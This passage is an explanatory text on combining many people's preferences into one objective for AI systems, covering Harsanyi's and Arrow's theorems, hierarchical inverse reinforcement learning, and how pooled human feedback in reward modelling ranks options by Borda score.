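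A robot that watches the ten commuters drive can learn that driving is better for each of them than taking the bus while the others drive. The other nine are part of each commuter's environment, as the cupboards were in the kitchen example. If the 8 in the table were a 2, all ten would behave the same, although they would then be better off driving. Watching for longer doesn't help, because there is never a day when the others take the bus.

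The robot could still get the right answer if it knew that people care about, for example, how long the journey takes, and knew how that depends on the number of cars. It would then have a reward for outcomes instead of for the act of driving, and could calculate the value of an outcome that has never happened. It could also ask people, but it would have to ask whether they would like it if everyone took the bus. All ten would say yes to that, even though they would all say no if asked whether they would like to take the bus tomorrow.

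Nobody punishes people for taking the bus, so no norm is involved here. If drivers did mock bus passengers, the roads would look the same, but better buses alone might not change anyone's behaviour.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

Adding up rewards is only one possible rule for an aggregate objective. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who want AI systems to follow people's aggregate preferences often appeal to his theorem. Economists speak of utility, which plays the part of the reward here. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the argument for a fixed set of people and outcomes, with three premises:

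1. Each member's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
3. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one member also finds it better, the group ranks it higher. (Economists call this *ex ante Pareto*.)

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

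U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

A member's utility can depend on what happens to other people, as it does for the commuters. In the driving case, everyone prefers the bus to the car, so the third premise is enough to rank the bus higher.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem for two people who divide some fruit, and the proof also works for drinks. Take one tea drinker and one coffee drinker, who can get separate cups. On each person's scale, let the worst drink be 0 and the favourite 1. Water is then 0.65, which means that it is as good as a 65% chance of the favourite and a 35% chance of the worst. On the group's scale, let 0 mean that both get their worst drink and 1 that both get their favourite. Let w be the group's utility if both get tea, and v its utility if both get coffee. The value of giving both of them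 water follows in three steps:

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the shared toss, either both people get water or both get their worst drink. In the split toss, one gets water and the other gets their worst drink, and the coin decides who. Each person has a 50% chance of water in both tosses, so neither person minds which toss takes place. By the third premise, the group is indifferent too.
2. For the tea drinker, water is as good as a 65% chance of tea. So if the coffee drinker is getting tea anyway, giving the tea drinker water has a group utility of 0.65w. In the opposite case, the figure is 0.65v.
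3. The shared toss is worth half the utility of giving both people water, and the split toss is worth half of 0.65w + 0.65v. The tosses are equally good, so water for both is worth 0.65w + 0.65v.

Repeating the same steps with each person's favourite instead of water shows that w + v = 1, so water for both is worth 0.65. If w and v are both 0.5, serving both people water is better than serving both tea, but if w is 0.7, tea is better. Both sets of weights satisfy every premise, so the theorem doesn't determine what the robot should serve. Harsanyi acknowledged in the 1955 paper that value judgements may influence the weights, and that his original premises needed an addition to guarantee that no weight is negative.

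#### Objections to the premises

Suppose there is no water, and the robot has to serve both people the same hot drink but could toss a coin to choose it. Under any weighted sum, the toss is worth the average of tea and coffee, so it can't be better than both. Yet many people would think it fairer than simply choosing one person's drink. Greaves cites Diamond (1967) among those who doubt that expected utility is the right standard for a group's ranking, even if it is right for each member.

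*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a similar theorem for policies in a decision process. The theorem needed its own proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered every lottery over them, while policies can produce only some lotteries over what may be infinitely many histories. In the coin-toss example, a robot trying to do as well as possible for the worse-off person would toss the coin, because the toss gives each person an expected reward of 0, while either drink alone leaves someone with −10. But no single reward function for the drinks makes the toss strictly best.

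The third premise can conflict with an equally weighted sum of people's rewards when they disagree about facts. Suppose an unlabelled tin holds either tea or coffee. The tea drinker is 90% sure it is tea, and the coffee drinker is 90% sure it is coffee. Each expects a reward of 8 from the tin, so both prefer it to water. But whatever is in the tin, one person will get 10 and the other −10, while water would give them 3 each. The sum therefore favours water, even though the third premise favours the tin. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, and suggests that designers try to bring people's probabilities into agreement. A robot that knows how its environment responds could tell the residents what it knows before asking what they prefer.

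### Comparing rewards between people

Even equal weighting has no definite meaning unless everyone's rewards are measured in the same unit. In the house without water, the summed reward is 20 for tea and −20 for coffee. If the coffee drinkers care twice as much, the totals are reversed. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) raises this problem for rewards inferred from behaviour. Doubling one member's rewards doesn't change the best policy for that member, but it can change the best policy for the group.

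Choices between lotteries don't reveal the doubling. Water is worth 6 on a scale from −20 to 20 to a coffee drinker who cares twice as much, which is still 65% of the way up. Mistakes could reveal the doubling if everyone had the same β, since the coffee drinkers would then name their favourite hot drink 94% of the time instead of 80%. But people who care no more than the others and make fewer mistakes would also reach 94%, because choices determine one person's rewards only up to scale.

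One remedy is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1. Tea then totals 6, coffee 4 and water 6.5, however strongly the coffee drinkers feel. But this gives someone who hardly notices the difference between tea and coffee as much influence as someone who gets ill from coffee.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from another premise, impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But we can apply this premise only if we can already tell when two people are equally well off.

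Harsanyi also proposed that someone judging an outcome should imagine having an equal chance of being any member of the group, with that member's tastes. In the house, the judge has a 60% chance of being a tea drinker, so the disagreement becomes uncertainty about which resident the judge is, and the drinks again average 2, −2 and 3. The judge has to choose before finding out, so waiting to learn which resident they are is not an option. But the judge still needs to compare what tea is worth to one resident with what coffee is worth to another.

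Some economists think comparisons of different people's satisfaction are meaningless, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction directly. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make them all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. These judgements can be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but in his view that doesn't make them meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends such comparisons, and suggests that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice could help in making them. Using this increase as a common unit assumes that it is worth the same to everybody.

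Which comparison between members is needed depends on the rule. A sum requires comparable differences in reward. Adding 100 to every reward of every coffee drinker raises all three totals equally, so the robot's choice stays the same. A rule that helps the worst-off member requires comparable levels of reward. After the same addition, the tea drinkers would be the worst off whatever the robot served, so it would serve tea instead of water.

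Even if people's utilities share a common unit, they may not measure well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from attitudes to risk, so they could correspond to the square root of well-being, for example. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other none. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the square roots add up to 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is mostly about what the word means.

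### When only rankings are known

A group can avoid comparing units by using only the order in which each member ranks the options. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, took this approach because he thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. The difficulty he found shows up with three people:

- Ann prefers tea to water and water to coffee
- Ben prefers water to coffee and coffee to tea
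- Cara prefers coffee to tea and tea to water

By two votes to one, they prefer tea to water, water to coffee, and coffee to tea, so whatever the robot serves, a majority would rather have something else. Arrow proved that other methods also run into trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, if there are at least three options and more than one person, no method meets all of these conditions:

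- it works for every possible combination of rankings
- it always produces a ranking of the options, never a cycle
- it ranks one option above another if everyone does
- it compares two options only by how people rank those two
- no single person's preferences always decide the result

The theorem doesn't rule out majority voting between two options, or methods that use the strength of preferences as well as their order. It also doesn't mean that every group will have a cycle. In the house of ten, majority voting ranks tea first, then water, then coffee. But tea beats water six votes to four even though water has the higher total reward, and tea would still win if the coffee drinkers disliked it a hundred times as much.

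## Learning a group's values from its behaviour

Before the kitchen robot can apply any rule for combining the residents' rewards, it has to find out what those rewards are. If it watches what people take each morning, it sees slips as well as differences in taste. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* estimates both by treating each member's reward function as a draw from a group distribution, which is also unknown. For the house, it has five steps:

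1. Start with a prior over the share of people in such a house who want tea.
2. For each possible share, treat every resident as a random draw who wants tea with that probability and coffee otherwise.
3. Use the logistic choice model to calculate how likely each resident's choices are under each reward.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to the share and all the residents' rewards together.
5. When a newcomer arrives, use the updated beliefs about the share as the prior for their reward.

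In symbols, with G for the group distribution and Rᵢ for the reward function of resident i:

P(G, all Rᵢ | choices) ∝ P(G) · Π P(Rᵢ | G) · P(choices of i | Rᵢ)

The product runs over the residents. Evidence about one resident changes the robot's beliefs about G, and through G its beliefs about everyone else.

Suppose the robot offers tea or coffee each morning, and 56% of all choices are tea. That rate would be expected if 60% of the residents want tea and everyone picks their favourite 80% of the time, or if everyone wants tea but picks it only 56% of the time. The robot can tell these cases apart from repeated choices, just as it could by asking everyone twice. Two choices by the same resident match 68% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. After twenty mornings in the first case, residents who prefer tea will have taken it about 16 times and those who prefer coffee will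 have taken tea about 4 times. In the second case, everyone will have taken tea about 11 times. The robot can therefore estimate how reliably people choose instead of assuming it. Habit can mislead it, though, because a person who repeats yesterday's drink without thinking looks like a person with a firm taste.

The model is most useful for people the robot hardly knows. Suppose it has learned that 90% of the people in another house want tea, and a newcomer there picks coffee:

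| Newcomer's choices | Probability that they want tea | Best drink to serve |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.90 | Tea |
| Coffee once | 0.69 | Tea |
| Coffee twice | 0.36 | Water |
| Coffee three times | 0.12 | Coffee |

After seeing a newcomer make one choice, the robot serves tea whatever that choice was, for an average reward of 8. A robot that ignored the group and started from even odds would serve whatever the newcomer had picked, for an average of 6. But newcomers who want coffee get −10 from the first robot and an average of 6 from the second. Using the group as a prior helps typical members but hurts unusual ones until the robot has seen enough of their own choices.

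### From one demonstrator to many

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) extended their method for a single demonstrator to cover several people doing one task or one person doing several. Each demonstration has its own reward function and rationality parameter, both drawn from unknown group distributions. In one version, the rewards for all the states must add up to 1. This fixes the unit of reward, which choices alone don't determine, but it also prevents the model from representing one person as caring twice as much as another about everything.

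Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm draws a candidate group distribution, along with a reward function and a rationality parameter for each demonstrator, and computes the resulting policies. It then weights the candidate by the product of the probabilities of each demonstrator's actions. This becomes slow for large groups. If a random draw fits any one resident half the time, it fits all ten residents about once in 1,024 draws. The two researchers suggest that a sampler like their earlier one may be faster.

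They also think the logistic rule is hard to justify as a description of a whole policy. Their second model instead puts a prior on how far a demonstrator falls short of the best policy. It infers likely policies from the demonstrations, then gives weight to the reward functions under which those policies would fall short by a plausible amount. For a finite list of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the expected error from using only K sampled policies:

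error ≤ (2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. It covers only sampling error, so it doesn't show that the prior describes real people well.

### Moral judgements from a few answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a hierarchical model to answers from the Moral Machine. This website shows people a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks whether it should stay on course or swerve, when each option kills somebody different. By October 2017, it had collected more than 30 million answers from over 3 million people.

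Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are young, old or doctors. A respondent's weights on these features determine the value of each outcome, and the logistic choice model converts the difference in value between the outcomes into a probability of swerving. The approach builds on a theory by Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in which people acquire moral principles by observing and interacting with others.

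Each respondent's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution for the group, with its own mean, spread and correlations. If one weight has a variance of 1 within the group, and the estimate from a respondent's own answers has an error variance of 3, the best estimate is one quarter of the respondent's own estimate plus three quarters of the group mean. Evidence about one weight also changes the estimates of weights correlated with it. If people who give more weight to infants usually give more to pregnant women too, an answer about an infant changes both estimates.

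To test the model, Kim and colleagues sampled 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, in groups of 4 to 128 people, and predicted the other five. Eight yes-or-no answers contain at most 8 bits of information, too little to determine 18 weights precisely. A model that treated every respondent separately got no better as the group grew, while the hierarchical model improved steadily. The hierarchical model also predicted better than one that gave everybody the same weights, so individual differences mattered too. The respondents were randomly selected from the site's visitors, and the researchers assumed they formed one group. The result shows that strangers' answers help to predict a person's judgements, but it isn't evidence that those strangers share a culture.

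The time people took to answer adds some information. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the US, responses were slower when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%. Kim and colleagues propose using response times in the inference, since a quick decision suggests a large difference in value between the options. The inference would then have evidence of how strongly a person prefers one option, as well as which option they prefer.

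They call the mean of the group's weights the "group norm", although nobody enforces it and it may not describe a typical member. In the house of ten, tea is worth 20 more than coffee to six residents and 20 less to the other four. In a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and spread, 38% of people would value the two drinks within 10 of each other, but none of the residents do.

### Two groups in a cooking game

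Moral Machine respondents only say what a car should do. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) instead watched people decide whether to make a sacrifice to help another player. They recruited 300 US adults online, 110 of whom identified as Latino and 190 as White. Earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivistic, so the researchers expected them to help more.

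The participants played a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks in separate halves of a kitchen each try to deliver as many onion soups as they can in 60 seconds. The left-hand cook has onions close by, but the right-hand cook has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can leave an onion on a shared counter for the other, but this takes time away from their own soups. The participants didn't know that the right-hand cook was a computer program. It called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

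Oliveira and colleagues measured altruism as the number of onions given away per soup delivered. In the first round, when every participant had the easy side, Latino participants averaged 0.24 and White participants 0.14. In the second round, participants moved to the hard side, and the program shared onions with only some of them. Participants returned to the easy side in the third round. Those who had received onions shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the rest shared about the same amount as before. The difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant in the third round.

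#### The learned rewards

The researchers then used the first round to train a reward function for each group. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it in their own pot or on the counter. Only 476 ended in sharing. A small neural network gave each game state a reward based on 18 numbers, such as the cook's distance from the stove and whether the other cook had an onion. Training repeated three steps: find a policy that does well under the current reward, compare how often it visits each state with how often people did, and adjust the reward to reduce the difference.

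Onions in the cook's own pot had a high value in both learned rewards. With that value set at 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. The researchers also divided the average reward along sharing traces by the average along cooking traces. This ratio was higher for the Latino group, and both groups' ratios fell between those of a reward trained only on sharing and one trained only on not sharing.

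Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the rewards would carry over to six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing was quicker than cooking in some layouts and slower in others. The Latino reward gave a higher sharing ratio in all six.

They also built a different game, in which an agent decides at each step whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents spend 1.2 units per step on average, but the first earns about 1.25 and the poorer one only about 0.25. The researchers transferred the learned values to this game by hand, replacing "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". They also added a penalty of 1 whenever the agent ran out of money. The agent with the Latino values donated more often than the agent with the other group's values, and both tended to donate when they had plenty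 and the poorer agent had run out.

No person played the donation game, so the test shows what the learned values imply under this translation but not whether the participants would have donated. The translation also affects the outcome. An onion in a pot is already on its way to earning points, and someone could equally have matched "I have the resource" with an onion in the cook's hand, which may have had a different learned value. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-chosen features can introduce bias and propose testing people on the donation game.

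#### What the sample can show

The first round gives good evidence that these Latino participants shared more on average than these White participants. But judging from the reported averages and spreads, the difference between the groups accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing, and the rest is between people in the same group. Using a single reward function for each group discards the variation within groups, which a hierarchical model would have estimated.

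The groups also differed in their share of women, which was 52% among the Latino participants and 78% among the White ones. Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning influenced behaviour too. Gender is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because men would have had to give away about 0.44 onions per soup and women about 0.06, whatever their background. But it could have widened or narrowed the gap.

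Showing that the learned numbers are the values of two cultures would take much more evidence. The study covers two groups in one country and one kind of helping, with no money at stake. It didn't measure what participants believed about the other player, so a participant who didn't understand the call for help would look selfish. One minute with a helpful partner also changed how much participants shared by about as much as the two groups differed. The paper cites a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard trust game differently when the instructions linked it to a local tradition of gifts. An earlier version of the cooking study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), argues that an AI agent should acquire its community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The experiment supports the more modest claim that inverse reinforcement learning can detect an average difference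 in one behaviour.

Learning from behaviour can also reproduce a group's prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what the agent learns and does, but no one can tell what to filter out just by observing the group, since its prejudices are part of its behaviour.

### Generosity or fairness

Sharing an onion helped the other cook and also made an unfair game fairer, so the participants' choices can't show which of the two they cared about. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, study this ambiguity with simpler choices. One person picks between two divisions of points, and the other person simply receives their share. If x is the chooser's payoff and y the other person's, one of their formulas for the value of a division is:

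U = a·x^γ + b·y^γ − e·max(y − x, 0)^γ − g·max(x − y, 0)^γ

Here a measures self-interest, b altruism, e the dislike of being behind, and g the dislike of being ahead. The exponent γ, which is not a discount factor here, allows large payoffs to count more or less than in proportion to their size.

Varying the payoffs helps to separate these motives. Someone who chooses 3 points each over 5 for themselves and 1 for the other person could be generous or could dislike being ahead. Generosity can't explain choosing 3 each over 3 for oneself and 5 for the other. But if γ is 1, no set of payoffs separates all four motives. For example, a person with a = 1, b = 0.2, e = 0.1 and g = 0.3 makes the same choices as one with a = 0.7, b = 0.5, e = 0.4 and g = 0. The first dislikes being ahead more than being behind, while the second dislikes only being behind. In this formula, only the way people respond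 to larger payoffs can distinguish these two people.

Stanley and colleagues used such a formula to model how people form beliefs about one another. In their model, an observer assigns probabilities to the possible weights and updates them with Bayes' rule after each choice. In one experiment, 83 people watched four programmed characters and each made 160 predictions of the characters' next choices. The researchers scored each model by summing −ln of the probability it gave to each of these predictions, so lower scores are better. Their model scored 5,811. The best of more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few fixed types scored about 8,470, only slightly better than the roughly 9,200 that a model would score by always giving each option 50%.

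In a second experiment, 73 students made choices and predictions in games with one another. Most gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight, but they weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, but expected other people to dislike being behind more. If this pattern is general, a robot that asked residents what their neighbours value could learn a misconception that the residents share.

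### What a value means and how much it counts

A robot that can run only a few policies has to divide a group into types, even though people may see one another as points on a continuous scale. The clustering algorithm by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues does this while learning what each value means. Suppose the members of a group agree that coffee scores 10 for alertness and 2 for health, while water scores 0 and 8. A member who gives alertness more than 37.5% of the total weight prefers coffee. If the robot sees someone choose water, it can't tell whether they care little about alertness or think coffee is worse for health than the others do.

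The algorithm therefore asks two kinds of question: which of two behaviours is more in line with a particular value, and which one the member prefers overall. It then works as follows:

1. Fit a separate reward for each value to the first kind of answer, using everyone's answers together.
2. Assign each member to whichever set of weights best predicts their overall preferences.
3. Adjust the weights and the rewards to fit the answers better, and repeat the assignment.
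4. Train a policy that can follow any set of weights, and ask members about behaviour it produces.

The last step matters because a learned reward may rank the original examples correctly but fail on new behaviour from a trained policy. Without this step, the learned rewards led to very poor policies in both test environments.

The first environment simulated firefighters who balance professional practice against saving lives regardless of the consequences. The second simulated a car that balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and representativeness again measures how well the clusters' weights match their members' rankings.

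| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated members | 15 | 28 |
| True sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters found | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Representativeness without step 4 | 0.915 | 0.771 |
| Agreement with members about what each value means | 0.95–0.97 | 0.75–0.89 |

Agreement was lowest for comfort, where the algorithm got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. It sometimes found two clusters with different preferences that led to the same policy. In the firefighter task, only 47% of the clusters had a policy exactly on the frontier of best trade-offs, although most of the rest came close.

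All the simulated members used the same definition of each value, so the tests don't show what happens when people disagree about what "safety" means. The algorithm would have to fit one definition to conflicting answers, which would lower the agreement score and could distort the weights. The algorithm also started with 100 comparisons of each kind from every member, or 400 per member for the car, before it asked further questions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say real applications will need fewer comparisons.

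Correlated values are also hard to tell apart. In a related project on individual drivers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a simulated road network inspired by Shanghai's. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver's choice of it reveals little about whether they care about speed or comfort.

### When members respond to one another

All these methods assume that each person's choices depend only on that person's own reward and surroundings. Suppose instead that Dina, who shares a pot with another resident, Emil, also cares about his reward. She wants tea, he wants coffee, and today she decides what goes in the pot. If she adds α times his reward to her own, tea is worth 10 − 10α to her and water is worth 3 + 3α, so she makes water if α is above 0.54. A robot that sees her make water might conclude that she cares about Emil at least half as much as about herself.

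But Emil decides tomorrow. If he makes water after Dina makes water, and coffee after she makes tea, then water today brings her 3 + 3 = 6 over the two days and tea brings 10 − 10 = 0. Dina would make water even if she didn't care about Emil. The robot could tell whether she cares about him on a day when he is about to move out, because he wouldn't be there to respond. Stanley and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the second person no decision, so their estimates leave out reciprocity. The participants in the cooking game who shared more after receiving help show that such responses can be large.

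An observer inferring rewards from people who respond to one another has to work out what each person expects the others to do. It can propose a reward function for every member, including how much each cares about the others, predict what everyone would do given those expectations, and then apply Bayes' rule as before. This is difficult because one set of rewards can lead to several stable patterns of behaviour, as with the ten commuters.

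A disruption can help the robot infer what the commuters prefer. Suppose roadworks force all ten commuters onto the bus for a month. If they stay on it after the road reopens, the robot has evidence that they prefer the bus when the others take it too. If they go back to their cars, the evidence about their preferences is weaker, because each may have expected the others to go back.

A norm also links people's choices. In the house where tea drinkers scold anyone who makes coffee, the robot can compare mornings when a coffee drinker is alone with mornings when others are watching. With coffee and water available and β as before, a coffee drinker makes coffee 62% of the time when alone and 48% when a scolding would follow. The robot would need about 105 mornings of each kind from one person before that gap was twice its standard error. If the scolding affects all four coffee drinkers equally,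 a hierarchical model can give each resident their own taste and estimate one shared penalty. The robot would then need only about 26 mornings of each kind per person for the same precision.

A considerate coffee drinker might avoid making coffee around others even without a rule against it, because the smell bothers them. The robot can distinguish consideration from fear of a scolding by looking at who is in the room. A considerate drinker will make coffee in front of someone who doesn't mind the smell but enforces the rule anyway, while a drinker who fears a scolding won't. The robot can also watch how people treat anyone who makes coffee.

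Knowing the reason for a rule helps the robot apply it in new situations. If the robot has learned only that nobody makes coffee, it won't serve any on the terrace, where the smell bothers no one. If it also knows that people scold because of the smell, it can predict that coffee drinkers would welcome a cup outside and tea drinkers wouldn't object.

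## What an agent learns from pooled feedback

So far the robot has known which resident made each choice. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually combine many people's comparisons without recording who made each one, and fit a single reward function as though one person had made them all.

Take the house in which six residents prefer tea to coffee by 20 points and four prefer coffee to tea by 40. The robot asks residents at random "tea or coffee?" and doesn't note who answers. With β as before, a tea drinker says "tea" 80% of the time and a coffee drinker about 6% of the time. The overall share of "tea" answers is:

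0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.059 = 0.504

In a logistic model fitted to these answers, tea's reward is about 0.2 points higher than coffee's. But the residents' average reward is 4 points higher for coffee, because 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 20 = 4. More answers would only make the robot more confident in the 0.2-point estimate.

The two results differ because answer percentages level off as preferences get stronger. Raising a preference from 20 points to 40 doubles its effect on the average reward, but raises the share of a person's answers that match it only from 80% to 94%. However strong the coffee drinkers' preference was, the share of "tea" answers would not fall below 48%, and the fitted reward would favour coffee by at most a little over 1 point. If seven in ten people were tea drinkers, at least 56% of answers would be "tea", however strongly the other three felt.

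Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe this as a hidden reweighting of people. If the differences between the options in each question follow a bell-shaped distribution, the pooled fit points in the same direction as a weighted average of everyone's preferences, where each person's weight is the average variance of their answers. People who answer almost the same way every time therefore count least. On the tea-or-coffee question, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a tea drinker and 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.055, for a coffee drinker.

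Average reward is only one possible aim, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's reward should get in the average. Most research on pooled feedback still evaluates methods by average reward, because a method that does badly on that measure is unlikely to achieve a better aim by chance.

### Pooling ranks options by Borda score

With more than two options, the fitted rewards follow a voting rule. Suppose the robot asks about every pair of options equally often. The fit is best when the model predicts the right total of wins for each option a:

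Σ (observed share choosing a over b) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

Both sums run over all options b, and a counts as winning half the time against itself. The right-hand side rises with r(a), so the option with the most wins gets the highest fitted reward. Dividing the left-hand side by the number of options gives the probability that a beats an option drawn at random. This is the Borda score, which Tsuchiya and colleagues used to define losses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference learning always ranks options by Borda score.

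Water is now also an option, worth 3 to each tea drinker and 6 to each coffee drinker. The scores below leave out each drink's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Borda score | 0.466 | 0.480 | 0.554 |

Coffee now ranks above tea, although tea still wins 50.4% of their direct comparisons. Tea does badly against water because the coffee drinkers almost always choose water over tea. So the pooled ranking of two drinks can depend on which other drinks the robot asks about. Here, adding water makes the ranking match the average reward, but adding a different drink could make them disagree.

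Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a person's identity, their mood, or the instructions they received. They show that pooling still ranks options by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution. The house doesn't meet this condition, since a resident who likes tea more than average likes coffee less.

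No other way of analysing the comparisons can always recover the average. If the residents always choose the drink they prefer, 60% of answers favour tea whether the coffee drinkers prefer coffee by 20 points or by 40. Tea has the higher average by 4 points in the first case, and coffee has the higher average by 4 points in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can be insufficient to determine which option has the higher average.

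*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also finds that comparisons can be insufficient for making a decision. Suppose one language model gives the better reply to a first prompt and another gives the better reply to a second. Comparing the replies to each prompt doesn't show which improvement matters more, so it can't determine which model is better overall. The paper proves that people's answers about how much they would pay can determine this. In the kitchen, residents who would pay 40 cents to get coffee instead of tea would outweigh those who would pay 20 cents for the reverse. But if people differ in wealth, their payments also reflect how much they can afford.

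### Estimating a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning* gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one number. One version fits a bell curve for each option, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. In both, training adjusts the distributions so that random draws from them reproduce the comparisons as well as possible. A reply that some people love and others hate should get a wide spread of scores.

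The first test of distributional preference learning used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everybody. One above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so its average reward still equalled its number. But the Borda score dropped from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda score, while the distributional version correctly estimated a much wider spread of values for options above 0.8.

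Their larger experiment used comparisons of chatbot replies. Raters had picked the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the mixture, without indicating in the data which instruction the raters had followed. They then used each model to score pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

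| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
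| List of scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A reply's cautious score is the level that only 1% of draws from its distribution fall below. The improvement came from this caution, because the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they used average scores. The models' results also showed that the data were mixed. In the bell-curve model, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together.

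The experiment tested reward models but didn't train a chatbot on them. Its hidden context was a difference in instructions, so it doesn't show how well the method describes disagreement between people. A wide spread can come from settled differences in taste or from one person's mistakes, and anonymous answers don't show which. If the robot asks only "tea or coffee?", it gets a single percentage, and an even split could mean that nobody in the house cares or that everybody cares a great deal.

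### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm by *distortion*. This is the average utility of the best policy divided by the average utility of the learned one, for the least favourable group of people. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy may deliver only half of what was possible. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, assume that people answer by the logistic model, and let the number of answers grow without limit. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

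(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For people who pick their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The proof uses a group whose answers give no information about which option is best. Suppose 1% of people value a special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 99% value the special option at 0 and each of the others at about 0.0043. Each comparison then splits 50/50, because the strong preference of the 1% exactly offsets the weak preference of everyone else. But the special option's average utility is 0.01, which is 2.34 times the others' average of about 0.0043. With many options, a method that uses only these comparisons will almost never identify the special one.

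Rewards in the house run from −20 to 20, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 makes β 40 times larger, or 2.77, and the worst-case bound is 1.57. With only tea and coffee on offer, tea's average utility is 0.45 and coffee's is 0.55. A robot that follows the pooled answers and serves tea therefore has a distortion of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, which is below the bound.

Gölz and colleagues prove that *Nash learning from human feedback* matches the bound, so it achieves the lowest possible distortion. Instead of fitting rewards, it looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Ranking by Borda score guarantees only that distortion is no higher than the square of the bound, which is 2.47 for the house. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

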